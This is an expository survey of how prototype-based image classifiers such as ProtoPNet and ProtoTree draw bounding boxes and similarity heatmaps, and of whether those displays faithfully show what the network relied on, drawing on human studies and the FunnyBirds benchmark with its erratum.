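# Faithfulness of bounding boxes and similarity maps as explanations of prototype-based image classifiers

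## How a prototype network classifies an image and draws its explanation

A prototype-based image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to a class by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training. Given a photograph of a bird, the network computes how closely some part of it resembles, for example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a training picture. It repeats this for many examples and adds up the results for each species. The explanation shows these same comparisons, matching a part of the photograph to the part of a known woodpecker that it resembles. Software marks the part of the photograph with a rectangle or a heatmap, a colour overlay that is warmest where the resemblance is strongest. Researchers disagree about which mark better shows what the network relied on, and some doubt that either does.

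Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), the design on which most later prototype networks build. They criticized post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure fits to an already trained network and which may not match what the network computes. With ProtoPNet, they tried to make the explanation part of the computation. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, and of 196 car models. On the birds, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes.

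### From photograph to species

In one of the paper's examples, the network receives a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and then over the previous layer's output, turn it into a 7 by 7 grid called the latent grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. If the grid were stretched over the photograph, each cell would cover a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the numbers in a cell may also depend on pixels outside that square.

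A prototype is a vector of the same length as the one in each cell. ProtoPNet has ten per species, so 2,000 for the birds. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells (subtract the two vectors, square the differences, add them up) and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when the cell and prototype coincide. The similarity falls as the distance grows, steeply at first. With an illustrative ε of 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The 49 similarity values, in their 7 by 7 arrangement, form the similarity map of that prototype.

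To classify the image, the network uses only the largest value in each prototype's map. This value, the similarity score, measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph. The other 48 values could all change without affecting the classification, provided none of them exceeded the largest.

In the woodpecker photograph, a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499, and its map peaked on the bird's head. A wing prototype of the same species scored 4.392. Under the same assumption about ε, the best cell for the wing was roughly nine times as far from its prototype, in squared distance, as the best cell for the head. For each species, the network multiplies every score by a weight and sums the products. A final step turns the 200 sums, called logits, into probabilities, and here the red-bellied woodpecker had the highest probability.

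The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. A late stage of training adjusts them and pushes the negative ones towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to depend less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one". An image that resembles a prototype of the wrong species can still score on it. In another of their examples, a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 on a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow.

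### Tying prototypes to training images

During the first stage of training, a prototype is a free point in the latent space, so there is nothing to display for it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective has a term that pulls some cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right species and another that pushes all the image's cells away from prototypes of other species. Prototypes therefore tend to end up close to training-image cells without coinciding with them.

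In prototype projection, the training program searches the latent grids of all training images of each prototype's species, finds the cell nearest to the prototype, and overwrites the prototype with that cell's vector. The prototype then corresponds to a specific row and column in the grid of a specific training image, which is the basis for showing a training picture in the explanation.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the effect. If the prototypes move only a little relative to their distance from the image's cells, and some further conditions hold, including weights of exactly 1 and 0, the logit of the correct class drops by at most m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much movement the theorem allows. No wrong class's logit can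 rise by more than the same amount, so a prediction stays the same if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice that. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is about 14 to 16, whatever δ is, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

In practice, projection may move the prototypes very little. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) builds on ProtoPNet's ideas to introduce ProtoTree, which projects its prototypes once, after training. On the bird dataset, they moved by an average distance of 0.002 and accuracy stayed at 82.2 percent. The theorem and the accuracy figure concern only predictions and don't show which pixels a cell's content came from.

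### Drawing the heatmap and the box

A prototype's location is given as a cell in the feature map, but people need to see pixels. ProtoPNet's drawing procedure converts the cell to pixels as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the 7 by 7 similarity map of the chosen prototype, before the step that picks out the maximum.
2. Enlarge the map to 224 by 224 by cubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 original ones.
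3. Lay the result over the image in colour. This is the heatmap.
4. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only the top 5 percent of its pixels reach.
5. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above that value. This is the bounding box.

The program does this once for the training image that supplied the prototype and again for each new photograph, and the explanation shows the two marked regions next to each other. (The bird collection also comes with rectangles around whole birds, which Chen and colleagues used to crop the pictures. Those are annotations by people and have nothing to do with the boxes at issue.)

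The enlarged map has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5 percent is about 2,500 pixels, the area of two and a half cells. The box will be roughly 50 pixels on a side if these pixels form one compact blob, but larger if they lie in separate places, because it must also cover the area between them. Since the cutoff is relative to each map's own values, a map with a low peak gets a box just as a map with a high peak does.

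ProtoTree differs in both how it classifies an image and how it draws its explanation. Its prototypes sit at the forks of a binary tree, about 200 of them for the birds, and each path passes only about eight forks. The similarity at each fork (here e raised to minus the distance between the prototype and the nearest cell) sets how much of the image's weight goes down the right-hand branch. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues report in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) that ProtoTree keeps the highest cell of the similarity map and sets the other 48 to zero before enlarging the map. This brings the picture closer to the decision, since only the highest cell counts, and prevents a box from stretching between two distant peaks. Cells are otherwise converted to pixels in the same way. Xu-Darme and colleagues add that four later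 networks, ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, inherited ProtoPNet's code and so would, at least in theory, share any fault in the procedure.

Chen and colleagues display the region of highest similarity because a prototype ought to respond most strongly to the patch it came from. They assume that a cell in the upper right of the grid represents only pixels in the upper right of the photograph. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) write in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the original paper offers no justification for enlarging the map to find the right pixels. This is a little harsh, since Chen and colleagues do explain why they display that region.

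### What the network uses and what the display adds

The original paper's central claim is that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". This is true of the 2,000 similarity scores and the table of weights, from which anyone can calculate the predicted species by hand. The drawing is not used during classification, so deleting the drawing code or moving every box to the opposite corner of its photograph would not change any prediction.

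| Element of the explanation | How it arises | Does the class score depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Copy of one cell from a training image's latent grid | Yes |
| Similarity map | 49 similarities, one per cell | Only through the largest |
| Similarity score | Largest value in the map | Yes |
| Class weight | Learned in the last stage of training | Yes |
| Heatmap | Map enlarged by interpolation | No |
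| Bounding box | Rectangle around the heatmap's top 5 percent | No |

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), a guide to testing such networks, likewise treats the reasoning process as correct by design and says that only the visualisation of prototypes lacks that guarantee. Carmichael and colleagues are less friendly in tone but make nearly the same distinction. In their view, the weighted comparison follows from the form of the model, but the heatmaps, the grounding in pixels and the claim to have found an object part do not.

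The ProtoTree paper blurs the distinction between a cell and the pixels drawn to represent it. Nauta and colleagues argue that their drawn tree is a faithful explanation because the cell it displays is the one used to route images through the tree. This is true of the cell, but readers see a rectangle of pixels, so the argument needs a further premise linking the cell to that rectangle.

### Receptive fields

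The receptive field of a cell in the latent grid is the set of all input pixels that can affect the cell's value. Each additional convolutional layer widens it, and layers that shrink the grid widen it much faster. Carmichael and colleagues report that its average size is the whole image for most of the deep networks that supply ProtoPNet's convolutional layers, and about 70 percent of the image for VGG19, the smallest they found. A single cell can therefore depend on pixels at the far edge of the image, while the box encloses a small region near the cell's nominal position. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but doesn't use it.

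A pixel that can affect a cell may affect it very little. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on the cell. It measures impact by the derivative, which is how much the cell's value changes when the pixel changes slightly. The paper's simplest case, a one-dimensional image passed through layers that each add up neighbouring pairs of values, shows why the effective field differs from the full one. After ten layers, a unit at the top depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by 252 paths through the layers and each end pixel by only one, and the middle five pixels account for 912 of the 1,024 paths. With more layers, the distribution of impact approaches a bell curve. The width of this curve grows with the square root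 of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number, so the effective field takes up a shrinking share of the full one.

This is probably the best argument for enlargement. If impact concentrates at the centre of the receptive field, and the centre lies about where enlargement puts the cell, the heatmap could be roughly right even though the receptive field is the whole image. But the bell curve comes from simplified networks, mostly with random weights, and Luo and colleagues observed that the effective field grows during training. One has to measure how far a trained ProtoPNet's cells draw on distant pixels, and the measurements have mostly counted against enlargement.

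### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and they thought it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A persuasive explanation that is wrong about the model would leave the judge worse off than one that looked odd.

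A box on a woodpecker's red head is convincing because people identify woodpeckers that way, and it would be just as convincing if the network had relied on the bark behind the bird. In one ProtoTree, by contrast, a prototype that separates the gray catbird from the black tern appears as a green leaf. Its developers concluded that the tree had learned a bias, since the terns in the training images usually have sky or water around them. They may well have been right, but that conclusion follows only if the pixels in the rectangle produced the score.

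Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusions apply here with little change. A designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any post hoc method. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. They cannot judge its faithfulness without knowing how the model works, and if they knew that, they would not need the explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a counterexample can always be found, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the results can differ from model to model.

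Even a correctly placed box doesn't show which features of the patch the network matched, and the dispute over boxes and heatmaps is about location. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype from the spotted catbird, a greenish bird, that matched a patch of a quite different colour. A person would have looked for green, but the network's similarity depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly on hue.

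### Two separate questions

That dispute contains two questions that the literature often conflates. The first is whether the box represents the similarity map, which can be checked by comparing the two directly. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, argue that boxes only approximate the more precise maps, and one of their examples is a box that covers almost an entire bird. The second question is whether the map represents the pixels that produced the score. Answering it requires knowledge of the network itself, which can come from its receptive fields, from tracing a score back to the input, or from altering pixels and running the network again.

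How well a box fits its similarity map is independent of whether the map marks the right part of the photograph. A box may fit closely around a map that highlights the wrong part, and an accurate map may be given a box that covers half the bird. Replacing boxes with heatmaps therefore addresses only the first problem. Opłatek and colleagues can be right that the map is a better picture than the box, even if Carmichael and colleagues are also right that it is a poor guide to pixels.

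The evaluation of *ProtoQuant* (2026), a prototype network, still relies partly on bounding boxes. It measures how far the box shifts when the background of an image changes, and a large shift counts as a sign that the explanation depends on the background. But the shift could equally arise because a second, slightly lower peak in the similarity map crossed the 95th percentile and the box expanded to include it, while the winning cell and its score barely changed.

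## What a bounding box leaves out of the similarity map

A bounding box consists of four numbers, the positions of its left, right, top and bottom edges. The similarity map behind it has 49 values, and the heatmap has 50,176. The box does not show where inside it the similarity is highest or how quickly it falls off. It also does not show the shape of the matching region, since it is always an upright rectangle, and it combines two separate peaks into one region. Because the box depends only on the top 5 percent of pixels, it looks the same whether the rest of the map is close to zero or only just below the threshold.

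### The same 5 percent in different places

How well a bounding box summarizes a similarity map depends on where the map's top pixels lie. If the map has a single round peak, the top 5 percent of pixels, about 2,509, form a disc 57 pixels across, and the box around it covers 6 percent of the image. The box is a fair summary of the disc, since only the corners of the box lie below the threshold.

Now suppose the map has two equally high peaks, one centred 48 pixels from the left and top edges and the other 176 pixels from both. The same number of pixels pass the threshold, but they form two discs, each about 40 pixels across. The box has to enclose both discs, so it measures 168 by 168 pixels and covers 56 percent of the image. Nine-tenths of its area is below the threshold.

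| Where the top 5 percent lies | Box in pixels | Share of the image | Share of the box above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round peak | 57 by 57 | 6% | 77% |
| Upright stripe, 15 pixels wide | 15 by 167 | 5% | 100% |
| The same stripe on a diagonal | 129 by 129 | 33% | 15% |
| Two round peaks, side by side | 168 by 40 | 13% | 37% |
| Two round peaks, on a diagonal | 168 by 168 | 56% | 9% |

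If the stripe is a long tail and the bird tilts it by 45 degrees, the box grows more than sixfold, although the matching region stays the same size.

A second peak can enlarge the box even if it is lower than the first. Suppose each peak falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 32 pixels, the width of one cell. With one peak, the threshold is then 68 percent of the peak's height. A second peak just below that threshold doesn't affect the box, but one just above it enlarges the box from 6 percent of the image to 49 percent. The similarity score is the same in both cases. For the woodpecker's head prototype, which scored 6.499, a second peak of about 4.4 would be enough.

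Some of what the box omits does not affect the decision, because only the largest similarity value reaches the classifier. The position of that value does matter, but the box shows it only when the region is compact. In the diagonal example with bell-curve peaks, the similarity at the centre of the box is about 4 percent of the peak value. The box also omits the height of the second peak, which roughly indicates the score that would remain if something covered the first.

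The same problem occurs with real maps. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, call the rectangles "overly broad and misleading" and show a case in which the heatmap lies on irrelevant background while the box includes part of the foreground. Two background peaks on either side of an animal would be enough to cause this, since a box containing both must span the animal. This error is serious because the box makes the explanation look reassuring when the network has learned to rely on the wrong part of the image.

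Opłatek and colleagues quantified the effect of losing the similarity map's gradation. In the synthetic bird benchmark they examined, the scoring rule gives every pixel in a box the map's highest value multiplied by the class weight, then sums the pixels over each body part to get its importance. In their example of a box that covers nearly a whole bird, the eyes received an importance of 333.04, compared with 0 when the similarity map was used.

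Some networks use more than one cell per prototype, so the second peak is part of their evidence. In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) built Proto-BagNet, which averages the five highest similarities of each prototype. They trained it to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. When they drew boxes by the 95th-percentile rule, the boxes for both ProtoPNet and Proto-BagNet surrounded the entire retina, even though Proto-BagNet has a much finer similarity map. They concluded that such boxes may not be useful when the evidence is spread over an image, as it often is in medicine.

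### A box for every prototype

The threshold is relative to each map, so the procedure would draw a box for every one of the bird network's 2,000 prototypes, even on a photograph with no bird in it. When a map is almost flat, small fluctuations determine where the box goes. When it is completely flat, every pixel reaches the 95th percentile and the box covers the whole image.

ProtoPNet's full explanation shows the similarity score next to the picture, so a reader who knows that 6.5 is a high score and 0.7 a low one can discount a poor match. The bounding box alone does not show that a match is poor.

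Heatmaps can also hide the level of similarity. If the software stretches the colours from each map's own minimum to its own maximum, every map has a bright red spot, however weak the match. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *HIVE* with heatmaps from other kinds of network. According to the supplementary material, they scaled the heatmaps together when people compared four, which preserved the differences in intensity, but stretched the heatmap to the full range when people saw only one. So a heatmap shows the level of similarity only if its designer fixes the colour scale, whereas a percentile box omits it whatever colour is used.

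### The case for the box

One advantage of the box is that it leaves the photograph visible. Davoodi and colleagues disliked the rectangles, but they also found that the usual heatmaps covered a large part of the image. This makes it harder for the reader to judge whether two patches of plumage look alike.

A box also has an edge, so software can cut out its contents and place them next to the prototype. Chen and colleagues argue that attention maps show only which parts of an image a network focuses on, while ProtoPNet also shows the known case that each part resembles. That comparison needs a patch with clear limits, which a heatmap doesn't provide because it fades out gradually. Chen and colleagues never proposed replacing the heatmap with the box. Their woodpecker figure includes both, the heatmap to show where the prototype responds and the box to mark the patch for comparison.

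The third argument concerns precision. The smooth, interpolated contours of a heatmap suggest detail on the scale of single feathers, but the network located its best match only to a cell 32 pixels wide. A plain rectangle makes no such suggestion about shape. (Its edges still sit at exact pixel positions, which the grid does not justify either. Forty-nine flat squares of colour would probably be more honest than both.)

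These arguments support marking a definite region, which doesn't require a rectangle around all of the top 5 percent. The software could box only the connected region that contains the highest value. In the diagonal example, the box would be 40 by 40 instead of 168 by 168, and just as legible. ProtoTree already comes close to this, because it discards all cells but the highest before drawing.

Davoodi and colleagues chose a third display, an outline around the area with activation above 70 percent. If that means 70 percent of the map's maximum, the two bell-curve peaks would get separate outlines, each enclosing about 2,300 pixels, and the photograph would remain visible inside them. But the outline's curves follow interpolated values, so they suggest more precision than a box does. A prototype that matches nothing well would also still get an outline, because the threshold is relative to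 the map's own maximum.

### What people make of the displays

Experiments with people could test the claim that boxes are easier to read. Several research groups have shown prototype explanations to people, but none of their studies compares boxes with heatmaps on the same network, so the evidence is only indirect.

*HIVE*, the largest of these evaluations, comprised 19 studies of 50 people each, all recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alongside two sources of heatmaps: GradCAM, a post hoc method that highlights the regions contributing to a prediction, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches. To have participants judge ProtoPNet's matches for themselves, the researchers removed the activation maps, similarity scores and weights, and shuffled the prototypes. Participants saw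 only the prototypes and the matched regions, which Davoodi and colleagues describe as the default rectangles.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the species they thought was right, so random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. The results below are for bird photographs, and the figures for the second task cover only photographs the network classified correctly.

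| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right choice among four | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 6.9 min |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 6.6 min |
| ProtoPNet matched regions | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | 13.6 min |
| ProtoTree matched regions | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | 10.4 min |

In the four-way task, the two heatmap methods are 26 points apart and ProtoPNet falls between them, so the differences between the underlying models are at least as large as any effect of the display. These results therefore shouldn't be read as a comparison of heatmaps with boxes. Participants also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 30 points for every method except ProtoTree. The more robust finding is that people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation.

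The study durations also don't support the idea that boxes are quick to read. The ProtoPNet studies took about twice as long as the heatmap studies, even though participants in the four-way task saw only four photographs with ProtoPNet and ten with heatmaps, according to the supplementary material. A single box may well be quick to read, but a ProtoPNet explanation contains many, and participants had to rate the similarity of each match. Most of the extra time may have come from these two differences.

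Participants in ProtoPNet's four-way study felt that they understood the comparison. After reading a description of the method, they rated their understanding at 4.1 on average, the highest initial rating in any of the studies. The average fell to 3.7 after they saw their results. These ratings fit the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, though the differences are small.

In a supplementary experiment that bears on the side-by-side argument, Kim and colleagues added three example photographs of the predicted class to the GradCAM and BagNet heatmaps. Accuracy in the first task rose by 5.3 and 7.1 percentage points, respectively. Having examples to compare with seems to help, but these were whole photographs shown beside heatmaps, so the benefit does not depend on drawing a box around part of the image being classified.

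The participants' similarity ratings had almost no relation to ProtoTree's scores (a correlation of 0.06) and no statistically significant relation to ProtoPNet's. The networks may compute similarity from features that people don't notice, or the boxes may have shown people the wrong pixels. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Davoodi and colleagues' experiments help a little here, because their participants saw the 70 percent outlines. They tested six prototype networks and ACE, a method that extracts visual concepts without classifying anything, on images of birds, cars, and a selection of cats, dogs and other animals. The paper reports the number of comparisons rather than the number of participants. In one experiment, with 1,984 comparisons, participants saw two matches at a time, each consisting of a prototype and the region it activated, and chose the closer match,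 both or neither. They selected ProtoPNet's matches 40 percent of the time and those of TesNet, the best of the networks, 43 percent. These percentages may be somewhat low, because a reasonable match could lose to a better one. Still, the mismatch between people and networks persisted when the researchers replaced rectangles with tighter outlines. However, the outlines came from the same enlarged maps, so they could also have been in the wrong place.

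Participants responded more favorably when asked only whether the marked part of a training image was good for identifying the subject. They accepted 65.5 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 89.6 percent of ProtoTree's and 95.2 percent of TesNet's.

The two projects' figures for how often people guessed the network's chosen class are their least comparable results. In the last experiment of Davoodi and colleagues, people were right 96 percent of the time for ProtoPNet, while *HIVE*, using rectangles, had found 54.5 percent. But Davoodi and colleagues listed the ten most activated prototypes in order, with a relative confidence and a class number beside each, and they used only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. A participant could do well by noting which class number appeared most often near the top of the list, without looking at the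 outlines. The ProtoPool result also suggests that participants relied on the class numbers. ProtoPool's prototypes belong to several classes at once, so each came with three class numbers, and accuracy dropped to 49 percent. Davoodi and colleagues defend their design on the ground that *HIVE* hid the activation values that the networks use. That criticism is fair if the aim is to test whether people can follow the arithmetic, but leaving the numbers out is better for judging the rectangles and outlines themselves.

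In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes, choosing from ten everyday classes such as ambulance and toaster. The participants were right 98 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 percent for ProtoTree, whose prototypes are not tied to a class. Only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class. The paper's figures mark prototypes with yellow boxes, but the paper does not specify what the participants saw.

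The researchers also inspected by eye a more precise display, which traces a similarity score back through the network to individual pixels. They did not always find it more convincing. For the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, the box on the prototype showed the back of the head while the traced map highlighted the beak, and they called the result incoherent. This is a judgement of plausibility, and they could understandably have made it even if the traced map were correct.

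Djoumessi and colleagues showed one ophthalmologist the five disease prototypes of Proto-BagNet as small squares, without the surrounding scan. She could describe all five, for example as soft drusen or as two drusen in transformation. The squares were 33 pixels wide, the size of the network's receptive field, so their size did not depend on a percentile. One expert and five patches are very little evidence, but they show that a rectangle can be legible without the 95th-percentile rule.

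Automatic measures are cheaper than studies with human participants. Schlinge (2025) offers a library of 22 such measures, 13 of them new, and applies it to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet. But automatic measures cannot be assumed to replace human studies. Kim and colleagues computed three common measures of how well a GradCAM heatmap falls on the object, and found almost no correlation between these measures and participants' confidence in the prediction.

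## A controlled test on synthetic birds

Faithfulness is hard to test on photographs because nobody knows for certain which parts of the image the network relied on. If an experimenter paints over a woodpecker's beak to see how far the score falls, a network that wasn't trained on painted-over birds may react to the paint as well as to the missing beak. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds* by modelling birds in 3D, so that they could render the same scene again without the beak. Opłatek and colleagues later used the FunnyBirds benchmark to compare boxes with similarity maps on the same prototype network.

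### Birds with removable parts

Each bird has a neutral body and five parts: beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 6 of wings and 9 of tail. From the 2,592 possible combinations, they picked 50 at random to serve as species. The rendering program varies the viewpoint and lighting and scatters objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert named the right species for 97.4 percent of the test images.

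To make missing parts familiar to the networks, the researchers removed between zero and five parts from each image in half of the training set. If each of those numbers is equally likely, about 42 percent of all training images lack at least one part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), which reuses the dataset for a different purpose, gives the figure as 41 percent. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so the training labels assign equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. Because the networks are trained on such images, a fall in the class score when the tail is removed in the test reflects the loss of the tail.

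For each test image, the benchmark measures how much each part of the bird matters by removing one part at a time, running the network again and recording how far the logit of the bird's species drops. Hesse and colleagues treat the five drops as an estimate of the parts' true importance, since the method assumes that each part contributes separately. That assumption can fail. If either the wings or the tail would be enough to identify a species, removing only one may barely lower the logit, even though the network uses both. All the drops may then be small, and their order may depend on minor differences.

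### Eight metrics

The benchmark converts every explanation into a part importance for each of the five parts and a list of the parts that count as important. For a heatmap, the program widens each part's outline slightly to include the edges, then sums the pixel values inside it to get the part importance. A part goes on the list if its share of the heatmap's total exceeds a threshold t. The program picks the t that best balances the completeness metrics against distractibility. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which applies the same protocol to other attribution methods, the program searches values of t from 0.01 to 0.50.

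| Metric | What it measures | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test images the network classifies correctly | Network only |
| Background independence | Share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5 percent | Network only |
| Controlled synthetic data check | Overlap of the listed parts with a set of parts that is enough to identify the species | List |
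| Preservation check | How often the prediction stays the same when only the listed parts remain | List |
| Deletion check | How often the prediction changes when the listed parts are missing | List |
| Distractibility | One minus the share of unimportant parts and objects that are on the list | List |
| Single deletion | Rank correlation between part importances and drops in the class score | Part importances |
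| Target sensitivity | How often the explanation for a species favours the parts typical of that species | Part importances |

All of these range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Hesse and colleagues calculate completeness by averaging the three checks, then averaging the result with distractibility. They use single deletion to measure correctness, their word for faithfulness, and target sensitivity to measure contrastivity. An explanation's overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

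To test target sensitivity, the program chooses two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no part in both pairs. The explanation for each species should give that species' pair more importance than the explanation for the other species does. The metric includes only images where removing the parts confirms that the network's scores depend on them in this way. Assigning importance at random would score about 0.5.

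The formula for single deletion is

SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) · Σ ρ

where N is the number of test images and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation for one image, between the order of the part importances and the order of the drops. It is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An explanation that gives no information about which parts matter more therefore scores 0.5. With five parts and no ties, ρ = 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks.

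Opłatek and colleagues give the ranks for one bird:

| Part | Rank by drop in score | Rank from boxes | Squared difference | Rank from similarity maps | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Eyes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wings | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tail | 5 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 26 | | 10 |

For the boxes, ρ = 1 − 26/20 = −0.3, so the bird scores 0.35. For the similarity maps, ρ = 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, so it scores 0.75. Most of the gap comes from the tail, which is at the wrong end of the boxes' ranking.

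### Filled boxes and summed similarity maps

Hesse and colleagues compute part importances for ProtoPNet from the bounding boxes of the species' ten prototypes. They give each pixel in a box the prototype's similarity score times its class weight, then add the values across boxes. A part counts as important if at least t percent of its area lies inside the boxes.

In the example where the box surrounds almost a whole bird, this rule gave the eyes an importance of 333.04 instead of 0. But for another prototype in the same figure, both displays correctly mark the tail.

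Opłatek and colleagues objected that the benchmark scored other methods from graded maps and only ProtoPNet from boxes. This is nearly right, but the benchmark also scored LIME, a post hoc method, from maps that mark each pixel as either important or unimportant. They replaced the filled boxes with a summed similarity map for each species, made by multiplying each prototype's similarity map by its class weight and adding the results. A part's importance is the sum of this map over the part. In one of their illustrations, the beak gets 488, the feet 371 and the eyes 74. They also changed the rule for listing important parts, so that a part counts as important if it holds more than t percent of the map's total, as with ordinary heatmaps.

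The original choice to score the box is defensible, because the box marks the patch that ProtoPNet shows next to the prototype, and a benchmark for explanations can reasonably score what people are shown. But a low score could then result from how the box is drawn rather than from the network.

The summed map doesn't match the network's calculation exactly either, since only the largest value in each similarity map reaches the classifier. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 6 in its best cell and 0.5 in the other 48, while a second has 3 in its best cell and 1.5 in the others, and both have the same class weight. The first contributes twice as much to the class score. But its map adds up to 30 and the second's to 75, so the second contributes two and a half times as much to the summed map.

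### The published results and the erratum

As first published, the comparison strongly favoured the maps. The single deletion score rose from 0.24 to 0.73, and Opłatek and colleagues concluded that ProtoPNet was much more correct than Hesse and colleagues had reported.

The score of 0.24 should have raised suspicion. It corresponds to an average ρ of −0.52, so the ranking of parts from the boxes would have had to be close to reversed. Imprecise boxes should add noise, which pulls the score towards 0.5, and it is hard to see why they would push it so far below that.

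The results for boxes and maps also came from different networks and different code. Hesse and colleagues had not yet released their code or their trained ProtoPNet, so Opłatek and colleagues wrote their own version of the experiment and trained their own networks. Their table takes the numbers for boxes from the FunnyBirds paper and those for maps from their own experiment.

After Hesse and colleagues released their code, Opłatek and colleagues found what they call a critical error in it. They reported and fixed the error, then ran both displays on the released network. They published the new results in an erratum, which they say should replace the original comparison.

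| Metric | Boxes, first published | Maps, first published | Boxes, corrected | Maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

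Fixing the code raised the single deletion score for boxes from 0.24 to 0.75, and switching to maps raised it by another 0.08. So the error accounts for about 86 percent of the difference between 0.24 and 0.83. The erratum doesn't describe the error, but it was probably in the calculation of part importances, because the fix changed the two metrics that use them and barely changed the other four.

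Opłatek and colleagues write that the inaccuracy doesn't affect their conclusions. Every change is in the same direction as before, but the sizes are different, and they mattered to the argument. The original figures suggested that drawing a box turned a fairly faithful explanation into a badly misleading one. In the corrected figures, the average ρ is 0.50 for boxes and 0.66 for maps. In the worked example's terms, the sum of squared rank differences is 10 per bird for boxes and about 7 for maps. Swapping two neighbouring parts in an otherwise correct order adds 2 to this sum. Maps do better, but boxes already contain much of the same information about which parts matter.

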